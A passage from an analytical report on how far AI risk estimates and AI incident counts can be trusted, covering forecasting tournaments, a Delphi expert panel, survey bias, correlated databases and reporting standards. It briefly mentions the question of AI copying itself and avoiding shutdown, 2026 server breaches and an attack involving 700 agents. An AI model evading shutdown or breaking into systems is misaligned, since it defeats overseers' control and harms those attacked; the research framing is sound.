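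The participants then looked for questions whose answers before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics would take such a finding seriously, and the concerned group would worry less if there were none. On average, learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the typical pair. The 2026 breaches are relevant to the METR question but don't settle it, because breaking into a server doesn't show that an AI can survive a shutdown.

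Past accuracy hasn't shown which side to trust either. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The experts were less wrong about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a formula that continued existing trends.

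### The Delphi panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise, so 34 to 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

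For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts answered once assuming no further AI-specific measures and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

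| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe, no further measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without further measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that these percentages can't be added up because the risks overlap and are probably correlated. Eighteen risks with a 10% probability each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event.

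Most of the experts expected substantial harm, but they disagreed sharply about how many of their 100 points to assign to the catastrophic category, especially for risks with no past cases. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of individual answers or of plausible risks. It would shrink if more people with the same mix of views joined the panel, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the experts agreed.

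The panel's figures are also far above those of the tournament's superforecasters, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, about 2,000 times lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities. Much of this gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The tournament's threshold was around 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study would count a $100 billion cyberattack that killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues say that their results are consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that loose standard even estimates of 2% and 20% would be consistent.

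### How a survey can create or hide agreement

The result of an expert survey can depend more on who answers than on what the typical expert believes. Suppose half of 1,000 experts put a risk at 1% and the other half put it at 20%. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second answer a survey, it will have 50 answers of 1% and 200 of 20%. The median will be 20%, and four out of five respondents will have given exactly that answer.

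Something like this may have affected both studies. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In the Delphi study, 163 of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, while others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually concerned about AI.

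Good forecasters outside the tournament can also disagree with those in it. A comment under the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose 13 participants gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 2.13%. The questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

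Question wording can have an even larger effect. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. The institute then asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, and gave examples of very unlikely events. The median fell by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a weaker effect among experts, who have thought about the subject before, but had no measurement to support this.

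People who disagree about a specific risk can also give similar answers to a broad question. When the institute asked its concerned and sceptical groups about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, their medians were 40% and 30%. The same people differed by a factor of 167 on existential catastrophe by 2100. Similarly, two experts in the Delphi study could both answer 20% when one was thinking of a pandemic and the other of a financial crash.

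A few very high answers can raise the mean far above the median. At the tournament's first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%. Even if the other 79 had answered zero, the mean would have been 0.27%, about 2,700 times the group's actual median of 0.0001%. The Delphi study reports means and the tournament reports medians, so some of the difference between their estimates could remain even if their participants held identical views.

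Finally, experts who have read the same papers or seen one another's answers don't provide separate evidence. Some members of the Delphi panel have also worked on incident data. AIID's founder, McGregor, is a co-author of the study, and most of its co-authors contributed as panellists. The researchers also adapted their scale of harm partly from CSET's work on classifying incidents. If the panel's concern rises along with AIID's totals, the panel may partly be reacting to those totals.

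From the second round on, the Delphi experts also saw charts of everyone else's answers. Seeing these charts can correct misunderstandings, but it can also draw people towards the middle without any new evidence. The first-round answers are therefore the better test of whether the experts agreed independently. Saeri and colleagues published their data, so other researchers can check how much of any agreement appeared only after the experts saw the charts.

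## Deciding whether separate estimates have converged

The Delphi experts saw one another's answers, which makes their agreement hard to interpret. Incident counts have a similar problem when analysts use the same database or read one another's results. To judge whether two or more figures have converged, an analyst can take five steps:

1. Confirm that the figures describe the same quantity over the same period.
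2. Trace each figure to the data behind it.
3. Compare the difference between the figures with their stated uncertainty.
4. Check how much the figures change as their sources add or correct records.
5. Explain any gap that remains.

The order matters because the third step is meaningless if the figures fail either of the first two. For example, the online security publication Cybernews counted 346 AI incidents in 2025, and Stanford HAI gave 362. If both were independent random counts, the standard error of the difference would be √(346 + 362) ≈ 27, so a gap of 16 would look like excellent agreement. But both figures come from AIID and largely count the same incidents, so their closeness is not evidence that AIID's total is right.

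### Two counts of deepfakes

Cybernews classified 179 of its 346 incidents as deepfakes, according to Voice&Data. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025, more than three times as many in half the time. Surfshark combined AIID with a list from Resemble.AI, which sells deepfake detection. If Surfshark and Cybernews defined deepfakes similarly, AIID could have supplied at most about 179 of the 580, and at least about 400 came only from Resemble.AI.

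The two totals therefore don't contradict each other, but they can't confirm each other. Surfshark's reported increase, from 150 incidents in all of 2024 to 580 in six months, also depends on whether Resemble.AI searched equally hard in both years.

Even a single database can seem to show opposite trends. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes an exponential increase in incidents, but incidents have fallen as a share of AI news.

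### How a blog post became a study

On 2 February 2026, Atherton published AIID's roundup of new incidents as a blog post. Under one heading, "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", the post cited 19 of the 108 new entries. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) also credited a study by AIID, while the Irish Examiner's *AI experts say deepfakes now at 'industrial' scale* called it an analysis. In May, Atherton mentioned the Guardian article in AIID's next roundup.

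Someone who searched for evidence of industrial deepfake fraud could find three newspaper articles and a database that refers to one of them, all of which lead back to the same blog post. The post was a reasonable summary of what AIID's editors had entered, but it didn't compare deepfakes with other methods of fraud, so it couldn't show that they were the default. Abraham and colleagues take the episode as a sign that the public wants such judgements, but even the expert panels they propose would need evidence from outside AIID.

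Other sources repeat AIID's annual totals in the same way. TechRound and Voice&Data both repeated the Cybernews figure of 346. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) takes its totals from Stanford's AI Index, which takes them from AIID. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to relabel AIID's incidents. The project's results have appeared in TIME and the 2026 World Disasters Report.

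Separate estimates can also rely on the same labels. Abraham and colleagues classified AIID's incidents with a language-model tool that one of them, Simon Mylius, had helped develop, and TIME interviewed Mylius about trends in the same database. If the tool systematically confused two kinds of incident, the error could appear in several publications, and readers could mistake it for an independently confirmed finding.

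Incident lists can also contain statistics. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an entry in the OECD monitor, relies on figures from the company Chainalysis, including $14 billion in losses. Another entry, OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), reports that the volume of deepfakes grew by nearly 900%. The monitor's count of scams is therefore not a fully independent check on Chainalysis's figures, because it is partly based on them.

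### Compatible but imprecise

Suppose two analysts have used separate data to estimate the same number of incidents. One gets 400 with a standard error of 60, and the other gets 550 with a standard error of 80. If their errors are independent, the difference in combined standard errors is

(550 − 400) / √(60² + 80²) = 150 / 100 = 1.5.

If the true values were equal, a difference of 150 or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so the estimates are compatible. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −46 to 346, so the true difference could be zero or more than twice the observed one. With errors of this size, the usual test would miss a real difference of 150 about two-thirds of the time.

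Very imprecise estimates are compatible with almost anything, so an analyst should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If the limit is 100, a standard equivalence test requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie between −100 and 100. Here the interval runs from −14 to 314, so the analyst can claim neither conflict nor close agreement. Even two identical estimates would fail this test unless their combined standard error were below about 61.

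If the errors are related, the calculation changes. With a correlation of ρ between them, the standard error of the difference is

√(60² + 80² − 2ρ × 60 × 80).

At ρ = 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 48, so the gap of 150 is 3.1 standard errors. Two databases that rely on the same news should make similar mistakes, so such a large gap would suggest a difference in definitions or a calculation error.

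Agreement between related sources is correspondingly weaker evidence. If *n* sources are equally precise and each pair has the same error correlation ρ, their average is worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Three sources with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 1.15.

| Correlation between errors | Three sources are worth | Ten sources are worth |
|---|---|---|
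| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 |

If the errors in news databases have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, three equally precise databases provide as much information as 1.15 independent ones, and adding seven more raises that figure only to 1.22. Adding one equally precise set of hospital records with unrelated errors to the first three would raise it to 2.15.

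ρ is hard to estimate because it measures the correlation between the databases' errors, not between their figures, which would rise and fall together even if both databases were accurate. Measuring the errors requires a fuller record to compare the databases against, which exists for self-driving cars but for few other uses of AI. In other cases an analyst has to guess ρ from how many sources the databases share, and should show the result for several values of ρ.

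### AIID's changing total for 2025

Late entries very probably explain the gap between 346 and 362. Incident 1328 was the first in AIID about an event in 2026. That event happened on 3 January, so the editors must have added the next 33 entries in that batch on or after that date. Seventeen of those entries concern events in 2025, one more than the 16 needed to close the gap. Stanford HAI's link to the OECD data ends on 2 February, which suggests it collected its data around then. Proving this explanation would require the exact download dates for both counts, and Cybernews may also have counted slightly differently.

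The total has kept rising. The entries in Atherton's later roundups give a rough idea of how much:

| Approximate date | AIID incidents for 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | 346 | Cybernews |
| Early February 2026 | 362 | Stanford HAI |
| End of April 2026 | 395 | 33 more in the roundup |
| End of July 2026 | 436 | 41 more in the roundup |

The 2025 total grew by 20% in about six months, more than the usual random error on a count of 362 (about 10% either way). The last two rows assume that the early February date is right and that the editors haven't since merged or redated many incidents.

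Revisions also complicate comparisons between years. Stanford HAI gives 233 incidents for 2024, the same number as in the previous year's AI Index, although AIID added seven incidents from 2024 between November 2025 and January 2026. Stanford HAI therefore probably reused the old figure. If so, its growth rate of 55% is fairly sound, because it compares counts taken about equally long after each year ended. Comparing the later 2025 count of 436 with 233 would give 87%, but only because incidents from 2025 had more time to be added.

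Abraham and colleagues try to correct for late reports by nowcasting, which estimates the eventual total from past delays. The average delay for AIID's self-driving incidents was 170 days. A very simple version for the annual total would divide the current count by the share of incidents usually reported by that date. If 83% of a year's incidents are usually in the database by early February, a count of 362 would become 362 / 0.83 = 436.

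This works only if future delays resemble past ones, and the delays in AIID depend on where its editors search. In Atherton's latest roundup, six of the 41 incidents from 2025 came from the search in Kosovo. In the previous roundup, seven of the ten incidents from 2024 were from Croatia or Bulgaria, after Atherton had searched Balkan news. A different search next year could produce a much larger or smaller revision.

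The roundups also change after publication. Atherton published the August to October 2025 roundup in November and updated it the following March, so analysts should keep a copy of the data they used.

### A gap that remains

Stanford HAI and McKinsey also ran a survey of business leaders, which does not depend on news coverage. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, even though AIID's total rose by 55%.

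Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. AIID includes many scams against individuals, which companies would have no reason to report in a survey. Affected organisations could also be having more incidents each, even though the share of organisations affected stayed at 8%. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%.

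That leaves 28% of affected organisations in 2024 and 21% in 2025 in neither group. If these organisations had eight incidents each, and the other two groups averaged 1.5 and 4, the overall average would have been about 4.1 in both years. If they didn't know how many incidents they had, the average for the rest would have risen from about 2.5 to 3.1. The survey is therefore compatible with a flat trend or a moderate rise. An analyst should report this uncertainty instead of averaging 0% and 55%, because the result wouldn't be the growth rate of any particular quantity.

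### What peer review can check

In peer review, other specialists examine a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They can ask whether its definition of an incident suits the question, run the code if it is available, and check whether the conclusions follow from the results. A careful referee could have noticed from the paper alone that the 85 months in Abraham and colleagues' self-driving comparison don't fit the dates they give.

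Referees can't check events that nobody disclosed, and they rarely see a company's internal logs. A referee could question the method behind the figure of 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack but could not read OpenAI's transcripts. Peer review also doesn't make a company's data independent, so Waymo's peer-reviewed study still depends on Waymo's own mileage data.

The amount of checking varies with the kind of publication:

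| Publication | Usual checks | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Several referees, often over more than one round | Well-examined methods, sometimes with old data |
| Workshop paper | Lighter and faster review | Early results and new methods |
| Preprint | Basic screening by the website that hosts it | Recent data, but readers must check the calculations |
| Expert synthesis | Comments from many specialists on drafts | A judgement about existing research |

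Papers at the main computer science conferences usually get a full review, closer to a journal's than a workshop's. The same research may appear as a preprint, then a workshop paper, then a journal article. These versions count as one estimate, even if the figures change slightly.

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known expert synthesis in this field. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and experts nominated by governments advise on it. It can be very useful for understanding why studies disagree, but it mainly assesses existing research rather than collecting new incident data. If a synthesis cites three papers that all use the AI Incident Database (AIID), they still count as only one source of incident data.

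Review can encourage false agreement, because reviewers ask fewer questions about a result that matches earlier ones. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the example of Robert Millikan's early measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly wrong. Later physicists moved away from it only gradually, because they looked harder for errors when their results differed from his. Incident analysts can reduce this risk by settling their definitions and exclusions before they look at anyone else's total.

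### The OECD's common reporting framework

Shared standards make it easier to confirm that two figures describe the same quantity. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria in eight groups, on topics such as the economic context and the AI system's tasks and outputs. Seven criteria are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to the harm. If two countries recorded these facts in the same way, analysts could match incidents across borders or compare only those above a certain severity.

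The framework standardises what a report contains, but it doesn't require anyone to look for incidents or report them. Because 22 of its criteria are optional, two countries could both follow it and still lack a detail that an analyst needs for a comparison.

Adoption of the OECD's definition of an incident looks partial so far. Stanford HAI uses it in its results from the business survey, and the European Commission aims to align with it where possible. But AIID and California's reporting law still use their own definitions.

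Common definitions can also make estimates agree without making them accurate. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 AI-related harms, and investigators in each can document the AI system's role in 200. One country lists only those 200, while the other also accepts 150 suspected cases and lists 350. If both then require documented evidence, their counts will agree at 200, but the second country's count will be less accurate than before if the suspected cases were real. Publishing suspected cases separately would keep the counts comparable without discarding the suspected cases.

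### A checklist for publishing a count

The right-hand column fills in the checklist for AIID's 2025 total.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit and definition | One AIID incident, including near misses; a composite story counts once |
| Period, and the date that determines it | Events that AIID dates to 2025 |
| Cutoff for the data | End of July 2026, up to Incident 1618 |
| Total and calculation | About 436: 362 from the AI Index, plus 33 and 41 later entries |
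| Original source | AIID, mainly from news reports; articles that repeat its totals are not confirmation |
| Duplicates and doubtful cases | AIID's editorial decisions, with no further checks |
| Revisions | Up about 20% since early February, and likely to rise further |
| Missing incidents | No estimate |
| Exposure | None, so the total gives no harm rate |
| Outside checks and interests | No independent recount; some of AIID's partners sell AI safety services |
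| Records for checking | The incident IDs, a saved copy of the data and any code |
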